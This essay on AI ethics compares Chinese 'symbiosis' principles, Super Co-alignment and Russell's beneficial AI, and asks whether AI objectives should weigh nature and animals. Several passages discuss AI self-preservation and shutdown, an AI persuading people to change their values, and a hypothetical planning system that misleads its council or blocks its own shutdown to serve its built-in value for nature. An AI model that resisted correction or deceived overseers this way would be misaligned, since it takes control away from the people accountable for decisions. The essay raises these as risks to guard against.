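| AGI and superintelligence (11) | Nature-inspired humanization; artificial consciousness; artificial emotion; empathy and altruism; safety; respect for privacy; avoiding bias and misunderstanding of humans; enabling human transformation; common morality and ethics; constraint mechanisms; existence protection |
| Humans (6) | Respect for life; empathy; respect for AI's privacy; avoiding bias and discrimination; creators' responsibility; legal adaptation |
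| Both (5) | Collaboration and coordination; mutual trust; promoting sustainable symbiosis; respecting each other's values, rights and freedom to choose; accepting different kinds and levels of intelligence |

Some of these requirements are instructions for engineers. For example, AGI should have consciousness and emotions and be at least as altruistic as humans. Others are more like a country's laws. AI must obey human law and help people become enhanced or digital humans if they ask. Humans must check the AI they build, respect its privacy as long as their own safety permits, and adapt their laws to the new members of society.

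The safety principle closely resembles Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. AI must not harm humans or stand by while they come to harm, unless following this rule would endanger human society. The exception makes sense if saving one person would release a plague. But it also allows an AI to abandon someone for the sake of society, and the authors don't say who decides when society is in danger.

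### May humans shut down an AI population?

Suppose a population of AGI systems runs in data centers beside a river in a dry valley. The water that cools them is running out, and the fish and the willows on the banks are dying. The nearest town gets its water from elsewhere, so no human is at risk. May people shut the systems down?

The main obstacle is the principle of respect for life, which forbids humans to threaten the survival of AGI as a group for their own overall benefit, unless there is an extreme risk to human existence. There is no such risk in the valley. But people who act for the sake of the fish aren't acting for their own benefit, so the prohibition doesn't clearly apply to them. The principle also requires humans to promote biodiversity, but it includes no guidance for cases where one kind of life crowds out another.

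Existence protection allows the AI systems to preserve themselves only if they don't endanger humans or "other intelligent beings". A carp might count as an intelligent being, but a willow surely doesn't. The principle makes an exception, however, for AI that breaks the law and that the legal system then decides not to keep alive. If a legislature limited how much water anyone may take from the river and the systems exceeded the limit, a court could order a shutdown.

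The principle of promoting sustainable symbiosis would support such a limit, since it requires humans and AI to protect the whole natural ecology together. However, under the principle of collaboration and coordination, AGI would help write the laws, and humans and AGI would be expected to reconcile their interests through empathy and altruism. The AI systems would therefore help decide the limit on their own water use, while the carp would need someone else to represent them.

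I think the best reading is that people should negotiate first, then legislate, and shut the systems down only if a court agrees. This process would be too slow in a severe drought. It also overlooks that people might be able to pause an AI system, store it and restart it when the rain returns, but can't bring back an extinct species of fish. If a pause doesn't harm the system much, shutting it down for a summer is a mild remedy, and the principles should permit it early.

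The answer also depends on how people classify the systems. If they classified the software in the data centers as machine intelligence rather than as a living thing, none of these protections would apply, and a regulator could order the owner to switch it off immediately. A company in a dispute over water would therefore have an incentive to claim that its software was alive.

### Super Co-alignment

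A later paper by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), proposes a way to make AI fit for such a society. They think current alignment methods will fail with superintelligence, because people can't reliably judge the work of a system much more intelligent than they are. They also object that these methods impose human values in one direction only. Their plan combines external oversight, internal motives and changes in human values.

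Software would do most of the external oversight. It would test an AI system's values, partly by trying to provoke bad behavior, then locate the failures, explain their causes and correct them. Developers would adjust several layers of safeguards as the system became more capable and human morality changed. Humans would still make the final decisions.

The internal part is meant to produce a system that behaves well without being told to. The system would first develop a sense of self, which includes perceiving its own body, remembering its experiences, and recognizing what it causes and what it can do. It would then learn to distinguish itself from others, work out what they think and share what they feel. Zeng and colleagues expect moral intuition, and later moral reasoning, to develop from these abilities. They compare this process with the history of mammals, whose care for their young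 gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. They also compare it with raising a child, and want developers to start while AI is still controllable.

Zeng and colleagues use Wang Yangming's "four-sentence teaching" to describe the current state of AI. Before training, AI has neither good nor evil. Training on human data brings in both, and alignment through human feedback is supposed to help it tell them apart. They think this can't fully succeed, because current AI has no self that could know anything. The comparison is a little strained, because Wang believed that people know good and evil innately, whereas engineers would have to build that knowledge into AI.

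The two parts are supposed to correct each other. An AI system that can work out what people believe is better at both helping and deceiving them, so it needs oversight. A system that only follows rules may fail in a situation nobody foresaw, so it also needs to care about the people involved.

The third part requires humans to change. Zeng and colleagues see no reason why a superintelligence would keep conventional human values, and they expect it to demand privacy, dignity and a right to exist. Humans and AI would then design the values of their society together, but only once AGI exists, because less capable systems couldn't take part. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees harmony, and that failure on either side would ruin the effort.

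In many cases, humans can share the design of values with AI and still keep the ultimate decision. An AI system could argue that people should stop eating meat, and people could listen and then decide. But the veto and the joint design could conflict if the system argued that a permanent human veto violated its dignity, and Zeng and colleagues don't say which would take priority. The veto may also be weaker than it sounds, since people who can't judge a superintelligence directly would have to rely on the results of the automated tests.

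### Teaching agents to help

Zeng's group has tested parts of the internal mechanism on small simulated agents. An early model, described in *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022), inferred other agents' mental states to help them avoid danger. In two later experiments, agents had to give something up to help others.

In the first experiment, *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) put two agents in a grid. Agent A first explored the grid alone and learned to associate its own distress with turning from green to red. When A later saw agent B turn red, the same "distress" neurons became active in A. These neurons suppressed A's simulated dopamine, which served as a reward signal, and A could raise it again only by ending B's distress.

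Agent A also had its own task. It lost one point for each step and gained ten for reaching its goal. To help B, it had to go to a different square. The researchers varied A's empathy by blocking some of its distress neurons, and trained it for 2,000 rounds. With empathy at 95 percent, A eventually helped in every round. At 70 percent it helped in five to nine rounds out of ten, and at 45 percent in three to six. At 20 percent or less it pursued only its own task, except in a further test, where it made a few rescues when B's rescue square was very close.

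These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but the agents did not discover altruism by themselves. Zhao and colleagues deliberately gave a large weight to relief from shared distress. A began to help when that relief made up about 47 percent of its total reward, so helping had to be worth nearly as much to A as its own task.

A more troubling problem is that A responds to B's color, so anything that turned B green would meet its goal. In this grid, B turns green only when A helps, but people can look happy when they are not. A robot that cared for an old woman on this principle might learn to leave the room before she started to cry instead of learning to cheer her up.

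The second experiment in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) was based on a Chinese story about Sima Guang, who as a boy smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent moved around a seven-by-five grid. It earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.01 for each step. It got no points from the grid for rescuing anyone or for leaving vats intact.

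Instead, the agent drew on its own experience. It invented many random scoring rules and learned how well it could do under each of them from any position. If it walked into a vat, it was stuck for the rest of the round, so it learned that being trapped is usually bad, whatever one's goal. It then applied these estimates to the trapped person. In the formula below, Qᵢ is the estimated value of an action under scoring rule i:

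empathy reward = average over all i of [Qᵢ(the other's situation, action) − Qᵢ(the other's situation, doing nothing)]

A similar calculation for the agent's own situation produced a penalty for side effects, such as breaking a vat for no good reason. The agent learned from all three quantities together:

total reward = (task reward − α × side-effect penalty + β × empathy reward) ÷ ((α + β) / 2)

The weights α and β determine how much side effects and the other person count in the agent's decisions. Tong and colleagues tested six layouts, four of which had a person in a vat. The full agent rescued the person in 99.5 to 99.8 percent of the final training rounds. An agent with only the task reward rescued the person in 98.7 percent of rounds when the vat stood in its way, because it smashed the vat to take a shortcut, but in at most 3.5 percent in the other three layouts.

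The side-effect penalty greatly reduced the number of vats broken when nobody needed help. In the simplest layout without a trapped person, the full agent left 99.2 percent of vats intact, compared with 0.7 percent without the penalty. In another layout, the full agent walked around to the far side of a trapped person because smashing from the near side would also have broken an empty vat.

This is a better model of symbiosis than the first, because the agent has to account for its task, another being and its surroundings at once. But with both weights set to 1, the agent sometimes smashed empty vats again to take a shortcut, so its good behavior depends on weights that people choose. Tong and colleagues also concede that the setting is too simple and that the agent does not understand morality.

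The method works partly because the agent and the person can both get stuck in the same vat. An AI system has never been thirsty, so it can't learn from its own experience what a dry riverbed means to a carp. It might make the same mistake as the marquis in the *Zhuangzi* who fed a bird wine and meat. For a symbiosis that includes nature, AI would need to know how other creatures live, as well as have empathy based on its own life.

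### Separate niches and limited lifespans

Xia also thinks AI needs something like a body, but for a different reason. He retells a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a robot that has to fetch a battery from a room with a bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same cart, so the robot pulls out both. An improved robot tries to work out the consequences of moving the cart, including whether the room would change color, and the bomb goes off before it finishes. A third robot runs out of time while sorting relevant consequences from irrelevant ones.

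Xia argues that humans avoid this problem because they are vulnerable and learn what matters from their bodies' needs. He concludes that AI with real common sense would also need a fragile body to maintain. Chatbots now answer many common-sense questions without a body, so this step is less convincing than it once was. But if Xia is right, such an AI would develop values of its own, which might be hostile to ours.

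Xia proposes two principles to prevent this. The first is mutual benefit, where humans and machines each do better because the other exists. In 1960, the computer scientist Joseph Licklider imagined such a partnership, with people setting the goals and computers doing the routine work. Xia thinks it would break down once machines had goals of their own. His second principle therefore draws on ecology, where two species in the same niche may compete until one disappears. He suggests keeping humans and machines in different niches. Machines could occupy deserts and leave the sunny plains to people. They could also carry bricks and sweep floors while people wrote poems and did philosophy.

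Each side should also supply something the other can't produce, such as data processing in exchange for electricity. Xia infers that a superintelligence must not control all production or have more general abilities than humans. These limits are useful but would be hard to maintain. AI moved into creative work such as poetry well before it took over manual work such as bricklaying, and a system with a narrower range of abilities than humans would hardly be a superintelligence. Xia also borrows the idea of a niche from ecology but leaves out most other species, including the many that live in deserts.

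The other principle, mutual recognition, is based on the observation that people also fight over religion, ideology and respect. Xia wants humans and machines to acknowledge each other's purposes and identities as valuable in themselves. Since recognition requires some common ground, he would also give machines empathy and a world they share with us. He concedes that success might create a new danger, that humans gradually decline and become obsolete.

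Sun and Wang recognize AI as a subject in balance with humans, but with much stricter limits. The equality exists only as an idea, and they don't want to expand AI's powers to match. They would make AI answerable for its actions and open to sanctions. They would also give it a limited lifespan and a body, so that it could learn values through its senses.

Sun and Wang propose limits on an AI's lifespan, abilities, resources and influence. For example, developers could build in a decay function that makes a model perform worse and worse until it stops working. They could also cap its size, its computing power and how often it draws on data, and assess its effects on society before these become uncontrollable. Sun and Wang reason that human values grew out of vulnerability and death, so an AI with an unlimited life would have trouble sharing them.

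It's odd to call AI an equal and then use a decay function to set the date of its death. If AI is a subject in any serious sense, the function needs a moral defense that Sun and Wang don't provide. Otherwise, it is only planned obsolescence, and a company could replace each expired model with a stronger one. The cap on resources is more promising because it could have prevented the crisis in the valley, and a government could introduce it without first deciding whether AI is a subject.

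### Would advanced AI be alive and kind?

Zeng, Lu and Sun count AGI and superintelligence as alive by definition, but offer no argument for this. Intelligence is a poor test of life, since bacteria are alive and superb chess programs are not. Under this definition, if developers improved a chatbot until it matched humans at the last remaining cognitive task, it would become a living being, even if nothing else about it had changed.

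Xia's account is better here because it at least names a feature that living things share, which is that they must maintain themselves or die. But a machine with this feature makes symbiosis more difficult, because it needs energy and materials and may compete with the rest of us for them. It may also have something to lose when people switch it off. The fragile body that is supposed to help AI share our concerns could therefore create the conflict that the rules have to settle. Zhao Tingyang, who wants AI to have no desires at all, would probably advise against building such a machine.

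Supporters can answer that the principles are conditional. If living AI ever appears, people should already have thought about how to treat it. This is a good reason to write such rules, but not to create the beings they would protect. Zeng, Lu and Sun go beyond writing rules and make artificial consciousness one of the goals.

They also predict that a superintelligence will probably be far more empathetic and altruistic than humans, because it will surpass us in every cognitive ability, including social intelligence. But it could understand people very well without caring about them, as a successful con artist does.

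In an experiment reported in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), simple learning agents had to regulate their own internal states and could share food. They shared reliably only when their internal states were linked, so that one agent's need affected the other. Seeing a partner's need was not enough by itself. Agents that were linked and could also perceive need shared more sensitively.

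This supports Zeng's group in emphasizing shared feeling, but it counts against the prediction that kindness will come with intelligence. Someone has to build in the link and make sure it survives. Sun and Wang cite a 2025 study in which further training on code caused widespread bad behavior in a model that had seemed well aligned. So even if developers gave a young AI system a good character, later training might damage it.

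Empathy may also lead people to favor relatives and members of their own group, as Zhao and colleagues note. An AI system that learned to feel for others by analogy with itself might feel most for other AI systems, and in the valley it might find it easier to sympathize with the data centers than with the carp.

### Who would shape whose values?

Even a kind AI could have too much influence over values that it shapes jointly with humans. Sun and Wang call one version of this problem "reverse value alignment", in which people start to adapt their values to AI. It can begin harmlessly, with people phrasing questions in the way a chatbot handles best. They may then start to think in similar terms and neglect whatever is hard to calculate. Sun and Wang compare this with Hegel's story of a master who becomes dependent on his servant.

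The best reply is that people have always learned values from others, and are often better for it. A guest from abroad might convince a farmer that he is cruel to his dogs. If an AI system persuaded him with the same facts and arguments, it would be strange to object only because the speaker was a machine. Humans would also be unwise to keep their present values unchanged, since those values have allowed much damage to animals and rivers.

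Unlike the guest, a superintelligence might be able to talk to every farmer at once, study what persuades each of them and adjust its arguments overnight. People could then sincerely approve each change and still end up with values they would have rejected at the start. The human veto in Super Co-alignment would help little, because people who had been persuaded wouldn't want to use it.

A useful test is whether people would still accept a change if they knew exactly how the AI had brought it about. To apply it, they would need time to debate among themselves without AI and the power to reverse a decision they regretted. Zeng and colleagues want alignment to proceed in repeated rounds, which would leave time for such debates, but they don't require them.

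In the collection on gongsheng, Xiao Ren, a scholar of international relations, describes the old tributary system of East Asia as a symbiosis in which smaller states deferred to a large one and received protection in return. Song reports his view that the system brought long periods of peace. In a symbiosis with superintelligence, humans would be in the position of the smaller states, so their safety would depend heavily on the superintelligence's goodwill.

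Animals and plants would have even less power, because they can't help design the values. Humans and AI could agree, without any deception, that the computing in the valley was worth more than the river. To prevent that, the carp and the willows would need a representative, as Christopher Stone proposed for trees. The representative would need the power to block the agreement and could have no stake in the data centers.

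## Is beneficial AI human-centered, and should it be?

Supporters of beneficial AI want machines to serve the values that people already have, whereas Super Co-alignment proposes that people and machines design values together. The best-known statement of this aim is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 that grew out of a conference on beneficial AI. According to the list, highly autonomous systems should have goals that align with human values, and AI should respect human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. It also includes the principles that all of humanity should share in the prosperity AI creates and that humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to machines.

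None of the 23 principles mentions animals, ecosystems or the environment. The closest is a remark that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and deserves careful planning. AI is the only nonhuman whose moral standing comes up, in a principle that covers what legal and ethical status it should have.

Although the principles don't mention animals, they don't exclude them either. Many people's values include a love of whales, and under the last principle, superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals, which may well include kindness to animals. But the same principle names humanity as the beneficiary.

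### Russell's uncertain machine

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has developed the most complete theory of beneficial AI. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* criticizes what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to go to the airport and then hears that her child is in the emergency room. Reaching the airport would still be the only objective of a car built on the standard model.

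Russell instead proposes three principles: the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. These preferences cover more than what people buy. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes a passage from Russell's book *Human Compatible* in which the machine learns to predict which life each person would prefer and could keep a separate model for everyone on earth.

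The uncertainty is what makes the machine defer to people. Suppose an AI system that manages a town's water wants to straighten a stream. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the residents would gain 40 units of benefit and a 20 percent chance that they would lose 60, perhaps because their children swim there. If it goes ahead, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = 20. If it asks first, and the residents stop the plan whenever it is bad for them, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 0 = 32. In general, if U is the unknown benefit to people,

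expected value of max(U, 0) ≥ max(expected value of U, 0)

Russell cites a proof that a machine uncertain about what people value has no incentive to prevent them from switching it off, provided that they know what is good for them and that asking them has no drawbacks. He also cites work showing that such a machine will tend to leave things alone when it is uncertain how much people value them. This could protect a good deal of nature even if the machine wasn't designed to do so. For example, it would tend not to drain a marsh without evidence that people didn't object.

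But if the residents didn't mind losing the trout in the stream, they would let the plan go ahead. The machine would have fully met Russell's standard, and the trout would have mattered only as something for people to catch, eat or look at.

### What Russell says about animals

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret reports two claims that Russell makes about this problem in *Human Compatible*. The first is that human preferences already include the well-being of animals, so a machine less short-sighted than people might look after animals well enough. This argument has some force, because many people dislike factory farming but still buy cheap chicken, and a machine that worked out what they would want on reflection might treat chickens better. Russell's second claim is that it would be hard to justify building a machine that cared about animals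 directly, because it would then care about them more than humans do.

So it is fair to call Russell's objective anthropocentric. Under it, animals count only if people care about them. The machine itself doesn't count, since Russell says that a robot has no interests of its own and that AI has no value beyond its ability to benefit humanity.

However, the theory could cover more beings than the objective does. In the podcast, Russell describes the machine as serving a human or "any entity" that wants something good done for it, and he mentions symbiotic species as a possible precedent for this relationship. In principle, then, a machine could serve an elephant and learn her preferences from where she walks and what she avoids. The theory is harder to apply to a wetland because a wetland doesn't want anything.

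Moret thinks animals should count directly, and mainly criticizes AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should do what humans would agree to want if they knew more and had longer to think. Moret asks us to imagine a version that consulted only men. Women would still count for something, because men care about them, but few people would accept the arrangement. Moret sees no better reason to let animals depend on the goodwill of humans, who already make them suffer in factory farms for slightly tastier food.

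Russell's machine would guess what people want mostly from their behavior, and it could guess what a hen wants in the same way. This weakens one possible defense of Russell, which is that women can say what they want, whereas somebody has to guess what a hen wants.

Moret's proposal covers all sentient beings, including wild animals, and Moret considers it plausible that suffering predominates in most wild animals' lives. A superintelligence that agreed might decide to remake the world's wetlands rather than protect them. A designer therefore can't add "nature" to a machine as a single interest, because what is good for frogs may not be good for the marsh they live in, where herons eat them.

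### Two objectives and a wetland

The disagreement is easier to see in symbols. Let x be a possible decision, let uᵢ(x) be how good it is for person i, and let wᵢ be the weight that person receives. The human-only objective is

H(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Russell told Gardels that even a simple AI system that maximized the sum of everyone's utility would respect different ways of life. Its decisions would reflect Chinese people's supposed communitarian values when they affected only Chinese people, and Americans' supposed individualism when they affected only Americans. Nature would affect the sum of utility only by affecting someone.

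The extended objective adds a term for nature:

T(x) = H(x) + λN(x)

Here N(x) is the value of nature in itself, and λ (lambda) determines how much that value counts against human benefit.

Suppose a company can build a data center on one of two sites. Site A is cheaper and closer to the power lines, but building there would destroy a wetland that protects a town from floods.

| | Site A | Site B |
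|---|---|---|
| Benefit to humans | 100 | 60 |
| Cost to humans of losing the wetland | −30 | 0 |
| Human-only score | 70 | 60 |
| The wetland's own loss | −20 | 0 |
| Extended score | 70 − 20λ | 60 |

A scores higher on the human-only objective, by 70 to 60. On the extended objective, A scores 70 − 20λ and B scores 60, so B scores higher if λ is greater than 0.5. If λ is 1, for example, B scores higher by 60 to 50.

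The value of λ means little without a scale for nature. If an ecologist put the wetland's own loss at 40 instead of 20, the verdict would flip at λ = 0.25. People still have to decide whether the wetland's loss outweighs 10 units of human benefit.

The two objectives are also closer than they look. Suppose that 24 of the 30 units that humans lose come from floods and poorer fishing, and that the other 6 are the residents' sorrow for the wetland's own sake. The human-only objective then already includes the wetland's loss of 20 at a price of 6, which is a weight of 0.3. More generally, if each person's utility consists of a private part sᵢ and a concern for nature aᵢN, then

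H = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) + (w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ)N

This has the same form as the extended objective, except that the weight on nature is set by how much people happen to care about it. Russell and Moret therefore disagree mainly about what should set that weight.

Russell's answer makes the wetland's weight unstable. It would fall to zero if the residents moved away and newcomers never visited, even if nothing changed for the frogs. A machine could also make its task easier by persuading the residents to stop caring. Russell recognizes the general danger. One of the unsolved problems he lists is how to keep AI systems from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

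The unity of heaven and humanity doesn't determine a value for λ. Wang Yangming's good person forms one body with grass and tiles but still puts some parts of the body before others. This ranking has no numerical weights, so an official who believed in the ideal could choose either site.

On some readings, it is a mistake to add the wetland's interests to people's. If people and the wetland are one body, the wetland's loss shouldn't be counted separately, just as a patient deciding about an operation doesn't add her kidney's interests to her own. Xunzi's hope that each thing should obtain what is appropriate for it also suggests a minimum for everyone, people and wetlands included, rather than the largest total.

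Some Western economists arrive at a similar structure without any Chinese sources. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing optimizing with "satisficing", or aiming for enough, and keeping development between a social minimum and the planet's ecological limits. It also proposes caps on resource use. A cap on the destruction of wetlands would rule out site A whether the site brought people 100 units of benefit or 1,000. A fixed limit like this is useful against a company that can always produce a bigger estimate of benefits, but it is a drawback if the only alternative site for a hospital is two hours away.

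In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) objects to adding up preferences even when only humans count. He asks why Russell's approach wouldn't feed a few Christians to the lions if enough Romans enjoyed the show. He also thinks that values such as friendship and justice often can't be measured on one scale, so there may be no single best choice to calculate. Russell has conceded one limit on the sum. He told Gardels that a person's right to life overrides someone else's religious belief that requires killing that person, however deeply held. If that limit is acceptable, a legislature could add another to protect wetlands without giving up the rest of Russell's theory.

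### From omission to planet-centered AI

Work on AI ethics used to mostly ignore nonhumans. In 2021, Andrea Owe and Seth Baum looked for work that valued nonhumans for their own sake. According to *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from Baum's own Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, they found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles or in 40 of 45 projects to develop artificial general intelligence. Most chapters in two anthologies ignored nonhumans too, including 38 of the 44 in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* and 13 of the other book's 17. The only nonhuman that the two books gave dedicated attention to was AI.

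Two years later, Singer and Tse reported much the same for animals in *Including animals in ethics applied to AI* (2023). They found discussion of animals in only one of 72 statements of AI principles (the Serbian government's), seven of more than 200 papers and books, and none of 77 university courses. They noticed that writers discussed the welfare of conscious machines, which were still hypothetical, far more often than the welfare of animals.

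More recent proposals give nature a larger place. *Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) argues that AI must become planet-centered as well as human-centered. It cites surveys in which 16 to 26 percent of AI ethics guidelines address nonhuman life, environmental sustainability or ecological systems. These figures aren't comparable with Owe and Baum's, despite the apparent progress, because a guideline can favor sustainability purely for the sake of humans.

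Pérez-Ortiz mainly objects that developers draw the boundaries of a problem too narrowly. Self-driving technology, for example, reduces a vehicle's operating emissions by 21 percent on average, because it drives more efficiently. But when travel becomes easier, people travel more, and some cars drive empty. Over the whole life cycle, including manufacturing and new infrastructure, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8 percent more than ordinary electric ones. A planet-centered designer would evaluate the whole transport system before calling the car green, and treat ecological limits as design constraints from the start.

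Pérez-Ortiz describes the earth as an interconnected whole to which humans belong. This position comes from systems science, but it is close to the environmental reading of the unity of heaven and humanity. Planet-centered AI is less radical than its name suggests, because Pérez-Ortiz wants it to complement human-centered AI. Projects would face stricter demands the more complex and irreversible their effects could be, so coordinating the turbines on a wind farm, for example, would need no special treatment. People would still set the goals, and AI would help societies understand how their choices affect the planet.

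Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also consider nature in *Positive Alignment* (2026). They compare alignment with psychology, which focused on illness for most of the twentieth century before it turned to well-being. They argue that AI should remain safe but also actively support "human and ecological flourishing". To avoid paternalism, they want users and communities to decide the goals of the AI systems they use.

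The ecological half of this is underdeveloped. Their subtitle mentions only human flourishing, and the elements of flourishing they list, such as health, meaning, character and close relationships, are all human. Letting users choose the goals protects people from a preachy machine, but it doesn't protect marshes, which can't be users. If a community thinks flourishing means more farmland, an AI system that followed its wishes would help drain the marsh.

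### How language models treat animals

Researchers have begun to test whether today's AI systems take animals into account. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten language models act as travel agents. In one scenario, a client who never mentions animal welfare wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. The agent chooses among seven options, including a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls and a flamenco show. Other scenarios involve elephant rides, camel rides, horse racing and marine parks. The researchers also varied prices, ratings and the order of the options, and scored 156 bookings per model.

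The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided animal exploitation 64.7 percent of the time, slightly below the 65 percent expected from random choice. The worst two, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, avoided it about 19 percent of the time. Results varied widely by activity. The models avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1 percent of the time. They tended to do better on activities whose cruelty had received more public attention, so they may have learned which practices are controversial rather than developed a general concern for animals.

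A score below chance doesn't prove that a model is indifferent, because the researchers deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to the client's request. Many human agents would have booked the bullfight too. The researchers also set up the AI agents to book without asking questions, so an agent that was unsure of its client's preferences couldn't do what Russell recommends and ask whether she minded seeing a bull die.

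In a second condition, the researchers told the models they worked for an ethical travel company that cares about people, animals and places. The instructions didn't name any activity to avoid, yet every model improved, by 17 to 77 percentage points, and by 48 on average. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94 percent. The models evidently could take animals into account but usually didn't unless told that animals mattered.

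An earlier study, *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), asked 17 models to judge 1,003 first-person remarks about hunting, leather, goose liver and other uses of animals. A language model wrote the remarks, and the researchers checked them by hand. The models classified 86 percent of the remarks as speciesist, or discriminating by species, but judged only 34 percent to be morally wrong. They condemned fur 49 percent of the time and meat 28 percent. The researchers also gave seven models dilemmas about sinking boats, and these models chose to save one human over several animals more often than people do. But when a dilemma described the human and the animal as having equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for either species.

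The 34 percent is a failure only by the researchers' own ethics. Most people eat meat, and a model trained on what people write will naturally describe it as acceptable. By Russell's standard, a model that condemned all leather clothing might be badly aligned.

Another result is a problem even by the human-only standard. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) reports that three small models, asked how much mind animals have, gave an average rating of 4.04 on a scale from 0 to 10, while a sample of 500 people averaged 6.25. If larger models have the same bias, an AI system that is supposed to represent human values would underestimate how much mind people see in animals, and perhaps how much people would give up to protect animals.

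Brazilek and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already names nonhuman welfare among systemic risks, so tests like theirs could become part of regulation. In a 2026 reply to critics, listed on PhilPeople, Singer, Tse and two colleagues agree that how much concern for animals to require can depend on the application. It would be reasonable to expect more from software that controls the ventilation in a henhouse than from a program that suggests recipes.

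### Why keep humans at the center?

One reason to keep humans central is accountability, and it doesn't require believing that humans are superior. Tasioulas thinks that a patient may not care whether a doctor or a machine diagnoses her cancer, as long as the diagnosis is right. But a defendant loses something if a machine sentences him, even if the machine is less biased than a judge, because it doesn't share in human solidarity and can't answer for its decision as a fellow citizen can. In the wetland case, too, the town needs somebody to question, vote out or sue if site A turns out to be a disaster.

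Battaglia supports this by treating responsibility as a burden instead of a privilege. She adopts an account on which people are responsible because they can control their actions and respond to reasons, not because they stand at the top of a cosmic hierarchy. She thinks this kind of human-centeredness can include care for animals and the environment, and she leaves open whether other beings might one day take part in holding one another responsible.

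A second reason is that people in different societies can agree on human welfare more easily than on the value of other creatures. As Jotautaitė and colleagues mention, some societies accept eating dog, horse, pig or kangaroo, while others forbid it or find it repugnant. An international agreement that AI must not kill people is more likely than one that AI must not help anyone run a pig farm. However, this is only an argument for starting with human welfare. Governments also disagree about human rights, and agreement is easier to reach when the animals affected are not represented.

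The most urgent reason is safety. Suppose engineers build λ = 1 into a powerful planning system, while the town council cares only about its residents. The council orders construction at site A. The system values A at 50 and B at 60, so obeying loses 10 by its own measure. Unlike the residents' refusal in the stream example, the council's order gives the system no new information about its objective, because the system already knew that the council ignores the wetland's own value. It therefore has a reason to resist. A weak system could only object in its report, but a very capable one might mislead the council or prevent anyone from switching it off.

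It would be worse still if the engineers had measured nature badly. If they had counted only birds, the system might flood good farmland to attract geese. O'Neill and colleagues note that nobody has yet solved the alignment problem. The Future of Life Institute also hosts a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. As long as people can't be sure they can correct a machine, giving it a cause of its own is dangerous, even if the cause is good.

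The engineers could avoid this conflict by making the system uncertain about λ and having it defer to lawful human decisions on the matter. It would then warn the council about the frogs but still follow the council's decision.

Finally, people can use "the whole" to excuse harm to individuals. With a high enough λ, the extended objective could justify driving 500 families from their homes to restore a marsh. Critics have made a similar complaint about the land ethic, which judges actions by their effects on the living community. Someone also has to decide what the whole requires, and that is usually someone with state power. The history of the Chinese ideal gives some grounds for concern here, since on Tang Daixing's reading the "human" whom Dong Zhongshu united with heaven was the emperor.

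Leaving nature out doesn't remove this danger, because a total that counts only humans can also justify sacrificing a few people to please many, as in Tasioulas's example of the lions. The families need rights that no total can override, whether or not it includes the marsh.

### More who count, the same who decide

Most of these reasons are about who should make decisions, and they still allow things other than humans to count for their own sake. A parliament could require every planning system to report the harm to a wetland separately from the harm to people. It could also forbid the destruction of rare wetlands altogether and give a conservation group the right to challenge a permit in court. An AI system would compare the sites, but an official would sign the decision and answer for it, so the machine would gain no authority over people.

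The travel experiment is a small example of this division. When the agents were instructed that animals mattered, they booked fewer bullfights and camel rides. This did not require giving them a permanent objective of their own or the power to overrule a client.

Supporters of leaving the final decisions to humans should admit that the hens will stay in their cages until enough humans want them out. Moret has good reason to doubt that reflection alone will bring that about, but also accepts that other considerations could outweigh the case for including all sentient beings directly. Building the right values into a machine would still depend on human judgment, because a much smaller group of humans, the engineers, would choose its λ, and the public couldn't vote them out.

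## How does the ideal compare with Western environmental ethics?

Environmental ethics became a branch of philosophy in the early 1970s, when writers in Australia, Norway and the United States began to ask whether anything nonhuman matters for its own sake. They were thinking about whales and forests, not machines. Four Western positions, one older than the 1970s, come close to the unity of heaven and humanity without relying on a concept of heaven.

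### The last man

The Australian philosopher Richard Routley (later Sylvan) imagined the last survivor of the world's collapse killing every animal and plant he could, painlessly if possible. In a 1973 paper, reprinted in Attfield's *The Ethics of the Environment* (2008), Routley argued that Western ethics permits this. Its core principle is that people may do as they wish if they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves, and the last man has no others to harm. Yet he seems to behave badly. Routley called the principle "human chauvinism" and concluded that the West needed a new ethic.

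In another version, a large population knows that radiation has left everyone sterile. These last people humanely kill all the wild animals and turn the forests into quarries and plantations, perhaps just to keep everyone employed. Routley thought they did wrong too, even though they aren't vandals.

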